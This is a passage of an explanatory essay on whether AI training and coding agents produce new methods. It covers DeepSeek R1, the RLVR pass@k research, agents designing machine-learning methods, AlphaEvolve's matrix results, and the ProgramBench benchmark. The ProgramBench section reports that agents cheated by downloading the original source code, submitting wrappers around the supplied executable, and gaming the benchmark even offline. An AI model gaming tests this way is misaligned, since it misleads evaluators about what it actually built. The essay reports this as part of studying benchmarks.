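R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. The base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages, and the reward for a correct answer did not depend on which language the model reasoned in.

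### The human examples DeepSeek put back

DeepSeek wanted a product that people would like to use, so it built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, using examples that people helped write. It collected correct, readable responses from R1-Zero, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained the base model on thousands of these "cold-start" examples before any reinforcement learning.

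DeepSeek then trained the model with reinforcement learning, adding a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the output easier to read. Another round of training used about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning examples that the model generated and DeepSeek filtered, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. A final round added rewards from networks trained to predict which responses are helpful and safe.

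The table compares R1-Zero, the model after the cold-start examples, and the finished R1. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After cold-start examples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
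| AlpacaEval 2.0 (user preference) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero had the highest scores on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions, which fits the idea that human examples can restrict reasoning. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of human examples. The model in the middle column had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning, and Guo and colleagues attribute its lower AIME score to the small number of cold-start examples. R1 also differed from R1-Zero in its rewards and its mix of tasks.

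R1's style is also largely DeepSeek's design. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek believed users would find "I" more engaging, so R1 uses it more often. Guo and colleagues warn that the vivid style may lead users to trust R1 more than they should, and that it is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

### The human design that stayed in R1-Zero

The base model was the largest remaining source of human assumptions. It had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a substantial amount of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues write that this training allowed the model to generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

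The prompt required R1-Zero to reason before answering, but the choice of training questions restricted it more. R1-Zero was trained on mathematics, coding, multiple-choice science and logic questions, all of which a program could mark. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because they are hard to check, so the model could not earn a reward for finding an original way to prove a theorem.

A solution therefore counted as correct if it matched the reference answer or passed the test cases. This allows unusual methods, as long as they reach an answer that somebody already knows.

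### New strategies or more reliable old ones

Guo and colleagues say R1-Zero developed its reasoning strategies autonomously. Other researchers suspect that this kind of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), mainly makes a model use its existing strategies more often. One test is to give the base model many attempts at each problem and see whether it ever succeeds.

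Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Researchers estimate it by generating n responses, counting the number that are correct, c, and calculating:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only wrong ones. In the earlier example, with one correct response out of four, pass@1 is 1/4 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 1/2.

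A model can do well at one value of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, and badly at another. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and a trained model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model scores 50% at every k, while the base model scores 2% with one attempt and over 99% with 256.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, coding and image-based problems. The table shows one experiment, in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on new competition problems.

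| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A similar base model, given many attempts, solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read one base model's reasoning for the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25.

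The paper also reports that the base model assigned the trained model's responses probabilities similar to those of its own most typical responses, which suggests that the base model could have generated them. This check used only two problems, so it is weak support for the paper's claim that all the reasoning paths were already present in the base model.

Coverage also declines less uniformly than Yue and colleagues suggest in their summary. When they compared six training algorithms on the MATH500 benchmark, all six trained models beat the base model at 256 attempts, by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. Their language models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, whereas R1-Zero has 671 billion, so the results don't directly show what happened in R1-Zero.

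### Why a model might stay within its old strategies

The update can strengthen only responses that the model has already produced. AlphaGo Zero had the same limit, but it could start from random play because every game of Go has a winner. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go program, so random text would almost never earn a reward. The base model's training makes success possible but also concentrates the search on familiar kinds of response.

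*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes a similar argument, that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a mathematical version, representing a model as a fixed list of strategies with probabilities and training as a change in those probabilities. It proves that once strategies are specialised, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on some question. This explains why favouring some strategies makes the model worse at some questions, but it can't show that training never creates new strategies, because the fixed list excludes them by assumption.

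Whether a strategy is already "in" the base model is also a matter of degree. Suppose a solution needs three unusual steps, each with a one-in-1,000 chance. The base model would combine them about once in a billion attempts, which no experiment would detect. Training on easier problems that each need only one of the steps could make all three steps common, and the combination would then appear. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, and their argument relies on what base models do in at most about 1,000 attempts.

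### Longer training and problems the base model never solved

Several replies to Yue and colleagues report that training does enlarge the set of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems through training that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, including some from a benchmark kept out of training. According to the paper, overtraining lowers the average pass@256, which hides these gains.

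Chance could explain some of the new successes. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, and could then succeed in a second round without any training. Another experiment in the same paper provides better evidence. A model trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts had a higher pass@256 than the base model on difficult benchmarks.

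*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a larger change on families of coding problems that base models failed even after many attempts. Rewards stayed near zero for a long period, then accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. This is hard to explain as a small increase in reliability. However, the problems were designed for the experiment and may not resemble ordinary programming.

Longer training doesn't always give such clear results. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper separately examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

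The order of training may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained base model improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model was first trained on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning improved only pass@1. The first procedure is closer to R1-Zero's, so the result gives some support to DeepSeek's decision to skip the examples, although 32 attempts is a much weaker test than 256.

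All these studies measure whether answers are correct, and none of the results above shows that a method is new. A model can use either a known method or a new one, whether or not the problem itself is new.

### Checking the methods themselves

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with their base models on physics and mathematics, examining individual reasoning steps as well as scores. Most improvement came from finishing within the token limit or from being right more often. The trained models also solved some problems that their base models had failed in all eight attempts, but after subtracting the reverse cases, these added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets.

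Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. After more attempts and a closer reading, only five still looked like real gains in physics. For another set of problems that the base model solved only occasionally, a language model identified 26 steps that had made the difference between a right and a wrong answer. All 26 appeared in the base model's responses. In 17 cases, the base model had written the step in a wrong answer and failed to follow it through.

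This is the most direct evidence that training amplifies existing methods, but it comes from base models that had already learned to reason at length, many of them from a stronger model's output. R1-Zero's base model had no such training, so it may have had more left to learn.

Models that use tools may have more room to improve. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions that require two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the trained model solved five that the base model couldn't and failed one that the base model could solve. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time, so the result is weak evidence for what Zhai and colleagues call a genuine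 expansion of capability. They also found that training had shifted the model towards the more successful of its existing strategies.

Experiments on combining skills have produced conflicting results. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. They recorded each solution's structure, or how its smaller calculations fit together. Trained models succeeded with structures they had not encountered in training, although some structures remained difficult. *OMEGA* (2025) instead found accuracy near zero in most settings where a problem required a different kind of strategy from the training problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that knew the separate skills learned to solve longer chains of problems only if earlier training had included some short chains.

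A model may also fail to apply a learned strategy to new problems. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes models that learned an effective strategy on familiar problems but went back to worse strategies when the problems changed.

Researchers can reward variety directly. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) added a bonus for correct responses whose reasoning the starting model was unlikely to produce. On a set of hard olympiad problems, pass@32 was 23% for the starting model, 29% after ordinary training and 36% with the bonus. The bonus rewards novelty, but pass@32 again measures accuracy.

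Nearly all of this research compares a trained model with its own earlier version. That doesn't show whether a strategy is new to people, because mathematicians may already know strategies that are new to the model, and the base model may already be capable of strategies that people don't know. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares models with people, using human solutions from the Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. Across 80 problems, four language models produced 50 valid strategies missing from the human set. They also missed many human strategies, and after three runs the best model had found 39 of 55.

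These 50 strategies are better evidence of unfamiliar methods than any pass@k score, but a strategy missing from one website's solutions may still appear in a textbook. The comparison also doesn't show which strategies the models learned from human text and which they learned through reinforcement learning. To find out, researchers could collect strategies from a model before and after reinforcement learning and compare both sets with a broad collection of human solutions.

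## Coding agents asked to invent machine-learning methods

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for machine-learning methods in *When AI Designs AI*. They gave six machine-learning tasks to coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. For each task, an agent received a description, data, an example submission and a way to get a score, but no instructions about which method to use.

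The agents could submit any program they could write and run in the time allowed, so their search space excluded very little, unlike that of a neural architecture search. The main remaining human influence was the language models' training data, which presumably included many papers on the same kinds of task.

### Measuring the distance from human methods

Yang and colleagues collected 327 human entries for the six tasks, with their papers and any available code. Language models summarised each method, grouped steps that do the same job into modules, and listed the options people had used for each module. Human experts reviewed the result and sent it back for changes until they accepted it. A method's coordinate is its list of choices, one per module, and excludes numerical settings and small differences in code.

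The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. An agent's method, a, gets its distance from the nearest human method, h:

distance(a) = minimum over all h of (number of modules in which a and h differ)

Suppose the task is to identify birds in photographs, and every method has three modules. The first prepares the photograph, the second is the neural network, and the third turns the network's output into a prediction. The network is either convolutional or a transformer, the type that most language models use. The table shows three hypothetical methods designed by humans and three designed by agents.

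| Method | Input | Network | Prediction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | Whole photograph | Convolutional | One model | |
| Human 2 | Cropped to the bird | Transformer | One model | |
| Human 3 | Whole photograph | Transformer | Average of several models | |
| Agent A | Whole photograph | Transformer | Average of several models | 0 |
| Agent B | Cropped to the bird | Convolutional | Average of several models | 2 |
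| Agent C | Outline drawing of the bird | Transformer | Average of several models | 1 |

Agent A repeats Human 3. Agent B differs from every human method in two modules, although people had already used each of its choices. Agent C turns the photograph into a drawing, which no human method did, but otherwise matches Human 3. The measure therefore rates Agent C, the only method with a new component, as closer to human practice than Agent B, which recombines old ones. Yang and colleagues say they measure differences between methods rather than novelty.

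Agent C's method also counts as inside the human-derived space, because when an agent makes a new choice that fits an existing module, Yang and colleagues add it to that module's options. A method is outside the space only if the modules cannot describe it. A method inside the space may still be one that nobody has tried. Even without the drawing, the two options per module allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and the human methods cover only three of them.

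### Scores on the six tasks

Yang and colleagues tested six agents: Claude Code with three different language models, Codex, Gemini CLI, and MLEvolve, a research system that evolves machine-learning programs. Each agent tried each of six tasks with and without a set of human papers and code, for a total of 72 configurations. In each configuration, the agent had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor and could submit up to ten solutions, receiving a score after each.

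The table compares the best human result on each task with the best from any agent.

| Task | Human entries | Best human score | Best agent score | Configurations that reached the human best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species in photographs | 44 | 0.9310 | 0.9355 | 1 of 12 |
| Emotions in text | 24 | 0.5518 | 0.5635 | 8 of 12 |
| Topics of papers in a citation network | 81 | 0.7803 | 0.7709 | 0 of 12 |
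| Missing links in a protein network | 27 | 0.7655 | 0.6488 | 0 of 12 |
| Transformer temperature forecasts (lower is better) | 76 | 0.3748 | 0.5047 | 0 of 12 |
| Weather forecasts (lower is better) | 75 | 0.2170 | 0.2070 | 1 of 12 |

Ten of the 72 configurations matched or beat the best human score, and eight of those were on the emotion task. That task had the fewest human entries, which may have left more room for improvement. But the protein task had almost as few, and the best agent there fell 15% short of the best human score.

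Some of the successes were narrow. On the emotion task, the eight winning scores beat the human best by 0.003 to 0.012. Each was the best of up to ten scored attempts, so luck could explain some of the smaller gains.

### How close the methods were to human designs

Of roughly 720 methods, 45.3% had the same coordinate as a human method, and another 28.4% differed from a human method in a single module. Only 3.2% fell outside the human-derived space. Among the methods inside it, people had already made 95.3% of the individual choices.

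The solutions from a typical configuration also covered only three or four different coordinates, which means many attempts adjusted a design the agent had already tried.

None of the 23 methods outside the space ranked in the top quarter for its task. If they had been as good as the rest, about six would have ranked that high, and the chance that none did would have been about 1 in 750. This calculation assumes the 23 were independent, but several may have come from the same run. The result suggests that the most unusual methods were usually worse, at least in the versions an agent could produce in a day.

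Less extreme departures sometimes worked. The best weather method differed from every human method in at least three modules, and its error was 4.6% lower than that of the best human method. In the best methods from the ten successful configurations, 12% of the choices were new, compared with 4.7% for all methods inside the space. Ten methods are too few to show that the new choices caused the success. All ten also combined the predictions of several models, which is a standard way to improve a score.

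### Imitation and other explanations

The agents' methods probably resembled human ones because of what the language models had learned in training, since the agents rarely looked at papers during the experiment. When Yang and colleagues supplied human papers and code, the agents opened only 5.4% of them. Five of the six agents could search the internet, but they looked for existing methods on their task in only 2 of 60 configurations. Supplying the papers raised the best score in 20 of 36 comparisons and lowered it in 15.

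The agents seem to have chosen familiar methods even when better ones were available. On the protein and temperature tasks, most of their methods were close to human designs, but their scores were far from the human best. Similarity alone is weak evidence of copying, as with AlphaZero's value for the queen. People had worked on these tasks for years and may already have found most of the good options, but that explanation would be more convincing if the agents had matched the best human results.

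The way Yang and colleagues built the space may also have made the methods look more familiar than they were. They derived the modules from human work and used language models to assign each agent's program to a coordinate. Human experts checked only a sample of the assignments. A language model could place an unusual program in a familiar category because no module described it better.

The percentages also lack a human baseline, because the study doesn't compare each human method with the human methods that came before it. Many research papers change one part of an earlier method and keep the rest, which would give them a distance of 1. If most of the 327 entries were like that, the agents' methods would look much closer to ordinary research.

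The small budget also favoured known methods. A human researcher with one day, one processor and ten attempts would probably start with something that already works. A new method often needs several rounds of adjustment before it beats an established one, and the agents had little time for that. The published human methods did not have to fit the same limits.

The results for MLEvolve suggest that training data isn't the only influence. MLEvolve and Codex both used the same language model, GPT 5.5, but at least 68% of Codex's methods were within one module of a human design, compared with 16.4% of MLEvolve's. More than half of MLEvolve's methods (57.2%) differed from the nearest human one in three or more modules. The software around the model changed how far the search went from human practice, but it did not improve the scores. MLEvolve's average rank was 10th of 13 without the human papers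 and 12th with them.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that also combines an open specification with language models trained on human text, but gives the models far more time to search. The paper's diagram assigns "What?" to the human user and "How?" to AlphaEvolve.

The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The starting program can be very simple. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

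1. It selects an earlier program to improve, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any instructions or papers from the user.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The scoring function runs the new program, often on easy tests first so that bad programs use little computing time.
5. A database stores the program and its scores. The selection rules favour good programs but also keep a variety of designs in use.

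AutoML-Zero used a similar loop, but it made random changes and tested trillions of programs. AlphaEvolve's language model has learned what working code looks like, and thousands of proposals are typically enough. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they still show that with a prior from human code, a much smaller share of the proposed programs is useless.

### Multiplying matrices with fewer steps

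AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. To multiply two 2 × 2 matrices, A and B, the usual method calculates each of the four entries in the answer as a sum of two products, so it needs eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of his products are:

p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Here a₁₂ is the number in row 1, column 2 of A. Adding the two products gives:

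p₁ + p₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

This is the correct top-right entry. Strassen saves a multiplication because he uses the same products again in other entries.

A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so multiplying two of them with Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the usual method. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix. With ten levels, which corresponds to a matrix about a million numbers wide, it needs (48/49)¹⁰ ≈ 81% as many multiplications as Strassen's method.

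Some earlier methods multiplied 4 × 4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications, but only in limited cases. DeepMind's AlphaTensor needed 47, but only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. Other methods work for a single 4 × 4 product but can't be applied to the blocks of larger matrices.

AlphaEvolve developed a program that searched for the 48 products, rather than proposing them directly. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard optimisation program to start from, which adjusts numbers gradually to reduce an error. They scored each new version by the fewest multiplications it reached and by how often it reached that number from different random starts. After 15 changes, the program added random noise, penalised large values and pushed the numbers towards whole numbers and halves.

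Machine-learning researchers already used noise and penalties of this kind. By Yang and colleagues' measure, the search program might have counted as close to human methods, even though its output improved on Strassen's algorithm. A study that examines only a method's design could therefore miss new results from running it.

People contributed more than the score. Mathematicians had already worked out how to represent every method of this kind as a list of products, which gave the program a precise object to search for. Novikov and colleagues asked in the prompt for values close to whole numbers. For some other matrix sizes, they got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

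### What other methods achieved

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve was the first method to find a 48-multiplication solution for 4x4 complex matrices. But Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, note an earlier announcement of a similar result. Their follow-up, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), credits that result to a November 2024 paper by Igor Kaporin, which used a conventional numerical method. Kaporin's solution requires complex numbers.

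AlphaEvolve's solution for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, A and B, belongs to a family of equivalent solutions, because multiplying A by a suitable matrix and B by that matrix's inverse leaves their product unchanged. Dumas and colleagues found a member of this family that uses only ordinary fractions, which makes it useful for many more kinds of number. Their 2026 version produces smaller rounding errors. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) still uses 48 multiplications but cuts the other operations, such as additions, from 284 in that version to 204.

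For other sizes, a search without a language model has done as well or better. Kauers and Wood (2025), in *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication*, started with correct multiplication methods and made random changes that kept them correct, looking for ones that removed a multiplication. The previous best method for multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 6 matrix used 56 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve's used 54. Kauers and Wood also reached 54, without starting from AlphaEvolve's solution. They improved the records for about thirty sizes, sometimes starting from AlphaEvolve's solutions. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) combines this kind of search with a way of building large methods from smaller ones and reports improvements for 207 sizes.

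These results make it harder to credit AlphaEvolve's discoveries to its language model alone, because a random search can also find new solutions when a computer can check them exactly and with little computation. However, mathematicians designed the search's permitted changes specifically for matrix multiplication. They provided by hand what AlphaEvolve's language model had learned from human code, and AlphaEvolve could also work on many other problems.

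### Exact checks and longer searches

This kind of search may find numbers that only nearly work. AlphaEvolve's scoring function therefore rounded each number to the nearest whole number or half, so that the final solution was exact. Algebra can then confirm that it works for every pair of matrices. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* explains that AI discoveries in mathematics need either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert to certify them.

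The scores in Yang and colleagues' tasks measured performance on a sample of data, so a slightly better score could be luck, and no score could prove that a method was the best possible. The scores did not penalise unusual methods, but these limits made them a less reliable guide for an agent trying to improve one.

AlphaEvolve also had much more computing time. It can spend around 100 hours of computing on scoring a single program, according to Novikov and colleagues, whereas Yang and colleagues' agents had 24 hours for everything. AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0, an older generation than the Gemini model in Yang and colleagues' study, so better language models don't explain its success.

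The two studies also chose different kinds of problem. Novikov and colleagues picked problems whose solutions a computer could evaluate well, and they highlighted the best results. Across more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Many of the solutions it matched were probably already the best possible, so reaching a familiar answer in those cases doesn't suggest a lack of originality.

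*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several similar systems built by other groups, including OpenEvolve and EvoX (2026). *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the approach doesn't depend entirely on Google's models and computers.

People still do much of the work of defining the problem. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a project to make encryption faster, a programmer gives AlphaEvolve expert instructions, an example program and a scoring function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. As with the package router, they had to see some attempted designs before they could finish the specification.

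### Whether an open specification is enough

An open specification does not reliably produce new methods when the training data reflects human design priors. A language model is more likely to propose methods that were common in that data, and leaving the choice of method open does not change this. Yang and colleagues' agents could submit almost anything but mostly submitted variations on known designs.

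This prior is weaker than a restricted search space, though, because a language model's training makes some programs unlikely without ruling them out. A long search can make them more likely. When AlphaEvolve keeps an unusual program that scores well, that program can appear in later prompts, so the next proposals start from it instead of from the most common design. The score also has to reward improving on known methods. In matrix multiplication, a known method could only equal the record, so the search had to find a new one to beat it.

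Most software tasks don't have a score like that. Their tests, including those in the ProgramBench benchmark, where agents rebuild programs, mainly check whether the program behaves correctly. Once a familiar design passes them all, a less familiar one cannot score higher.

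## Programs rebuilt with no architecture given

Researchers from Meta, Stanford and Harvard introduced *ProgramBench* in May 2026 to test whether language models can design software, not just write it (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026). An agent receives a working program and its documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The agent chooses the programming language and how to divide the code into files, modules and functions.

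### Benchmarks that supplied the architecture

Earlier benchmarks also had models build whole projects, but supplied much of the design. Commit0 uses 54 Python libraries. Its designers deleted the code inside every function and kept the headers, which give each function's name and inputs. The model writes the missing code, and its score is the share of the library's original tests that pass.

Those tests call functions by name, just as the over-strict sorting test called partition(). Commit0 avoids that test's unfairness by giving the model the names in advance. However, this also fixes the software architecture, because if the model divided the library differently, the functions the tests call would not exist.

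DevBench supplies a requirements document and diagrams in UML, a standard notation for drawing the parts of a program. NL2Repo-Bench describes the expected structure in ordinary language and leaves the agent to create the folders and files. Yang and colleagues argue that models taking these benchmarks fill in a structure somebody else designed, so the results can't show how the models would divide up a program themselves.

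In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), lead author John Yang says he wanted to leave the solution space completely up to the model. His co-author Kilian Lieret suggested judging the finished program instead of its implementation. Tests that only run a program don't depend on the names of its functions, so the researchers could drop the skeleton.

### From an open-source program to a task

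A compiled program exists in two forms: source code, which people write and read, and an executable, the file that the computer runs. Yang and colleagues took open-source programs written mostly in C, C++, Rust and Go, and had an AI agent do most of the preparation:

1. The agent compiles the source code into an executable.
2. It explores the executable, the source code, the documentation and any existing tests, then writes behavioural tests.
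3. It collects the documentation for users and removes anything that describes how the program works inside.
4. The researchers copy the executable and this documentation into a new environment, with any files that an agent couldn't make for itself, such as sample images.

The agent being tested can run the executable but can't read the file, so it can't translate the machine code back into source code. It never receives the tests.

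The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the widely used database SQLite and the audio and video converter FFmpeg. The median program has 8,635 lines of code and the largest has 2.7 million. The tasks have 248,853 tests in total, with a median of 770 per task.

Each test runs the new program on a chosen input and checks effects such as the text it prints, the files it creates and its exit code, a number that reports success or failure. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecFirst*, write the score as:

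test pass rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[B̂(aᵢ, sᵢ) = B(aᵢ, sᵢ)]

B is the original program, B̂ is the new one, and N is the number of tests. In test i, both programs receive the same command-line arguments, aᵢ, and input text, sᵢ. The bracket is 1 if their results match and 0 otherwise. If the new program matches on 760 of 770 tests, its pass rate is 98.7%. ProgramBench calls a task "almost resolved" when at least 95% of its tests pass, and "resolved" only when all of them do.

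To avoid accepting incorrect programs, the researchers had the test-writing agent measure line coverage, the share of source code lines that run during the tests, and keep adding tests to reach the lines it had missed. An automatic check flagged weak tests, such as those that only confirmed a normal exit. This cut the share of tests that a trivially wrong program could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%, and the researchers then discarded any tests that such a program could still pass.

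In a sample of 100 projects, the new tests covered 79.7% of lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. In the 12 projects where the developers had written dedicated behavioural tests, their tests covered slightly more than the new ones, 66.1% compared with 62.2%. A line counts as covered if it ran, even if no test checked its result.

### Ruling out copies of the original

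An easy way to satisfy a purely behavioural specification is to submit the original program. In early trials with internet access, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes worked out which project the executable came from and downloaded the source code. Occasionally an agent submitted a wrapper, a short program that passed every request to the executable it had received.

Yang and colleagues considered this cheating and told the agents not to do it. They then gave four models internet access and had nine AI judges review each run. A majority of the judges flagged cheating in 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. For the first three models, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks. One agent read the source code of libraries that the original program used, but not the program's own code. Five judges called that cheating and four didn't.

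The researchers block all internet access and, before scoring, delete any copy of the original executable. The full specification therefore covers what the program must do and a few ways an agent may *not* produce it. These rules prohibit copying without favouring any architecture, but they can't remove code memorized in training. All 200 projects are open source, so their code may have been in the models' training data.

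The restrictions may also have left loopholes. Snorkel AI (2026), in results for its own coding benchmark, mentions that the ProgramBench team has described agents gaming ProgramBench even with the internet blocked.

### Scores since May 2026

At launch, none of the nine models resolved any task. Only three almost resolved any: Claude Opus 4.7 (3.0% of tasks), Claude Opus 4.6 (2.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.6%).

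The stricter measure is very hard to meet. A program with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test would pass all 770 tests in a median task only 46% of the time (0.999⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 0.46). Real failures tend to come in groups because one missing feature can make many tests fail, so this figure is only a rough guide.

About a week later, GPT-5.5 became the first model to resolve a task, which was to rebuild cmatrix, a terminal animation. Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, reports that the model used C at one effort setting and Python at the other. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed GPT-5.5 on 13 May with 0.5% of tasks resolved (1 task) and 13.5% almost resolved (27 tasks).

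Scores seem to have risen since. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 7.00% ± 1.81, third among 66 models. This appears to be the share of ProgramBench tasks the model resolved in September. The margin matches the standard error for 14 successes in 200 tasks.

Scores listed for recent models may sometimes come from a different model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of 5.1, had a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench. In a fallback, Anthropic's safeguards pass a request to a less capable model, so testers may have measured that model instead.

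Epoch AI, a research institute, reported much better early results on MirrorCode, a smaller benchmark of the same kind. Claude Opus 4.6, which resolved no tasks in ProgramBench, rebuilt almost every MirrorCode program up to the size of gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees.

The two benchmarks use different programs. People prepared MirrorCode's roughly 30 programs with a lot of manual checking, whereas an AI agent prepared most of ProgramBench. Epoch allowed up to about $550 of computing on one of MirrorCode's harder programs, while Opus 4.6 used an average of $11.38 per task in ProgramBench. A higher limit alone might not have helped in ProgramBench, because the agents chose to stop in 98.1% of runs. Still, the MirrorCode results suggest that ProgramBench's zero scores at launch reflected the tasks, the scoring and the agents' early stopping as well as the models' ability.

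### Fewer files and fewer functions

Yang and colleagues compared the agents' programs with the human originals. To make sure that both did roughly the same job, they used only solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, which left 207 runs on 88 tasks.

The agents' programs had a median of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and 85% were shorter than the program they copied. They had a median of 3 files, compared with 15 for the originals, and most had all or nearly all of their code in one file or a handful. Human programmers usually sort files into nested folders, but 67% of the agents' programs had fewer levels of folders than the original, and only 2% had more.

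The table shows the median number of functions and their average length for four models. The figures for the original programs vary because each model reached 75% on a different set of tasks.

| Model | Functions in originals | Functions in agent's programs | Lines per function, originals | Lines per function, agent's programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 | 35 |
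| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 | 26 |

Part of the difference in length probably has causes other than design. A program that passes 75% of the tests may lack some of the original's features. Python, the agents' most common choice, usually needs fewer lines than C for the same job. The originals may also contain code for speed or for running on other operating systems, neither of which the tests check.

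The agents' shorter programs explain only part of the gap in file counts. The originals had roughly one file for every 205 lines (3,068 / 15). At that rate, the agents' roughly 1,172 lines would fill about six files, but they used three. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the agents would have used fewer files even for programs of the same length.

### Why agents choose a single file

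People often write single-file programs, though rarely for software as large as most of these originals, so the format is not a new kind of solution. The agents may still have used unfamiliar methods inside their files, but counting lines and functions can't show whether they did. That would require comparing the methods themselves with human ones, as *When AI Designs AI* did for agents' machine-learning programs.

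Whether a single file is a shortcut depends on what the user wanted. ProgramBench checks only what a program does with a given input. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a solution could be orders of magnitude slower than the original, or use far more memory or disk space, and still pass. The tests also can't measure how easily someone could change the program later, and making such changes easier is a major reason for dividing code into modules.

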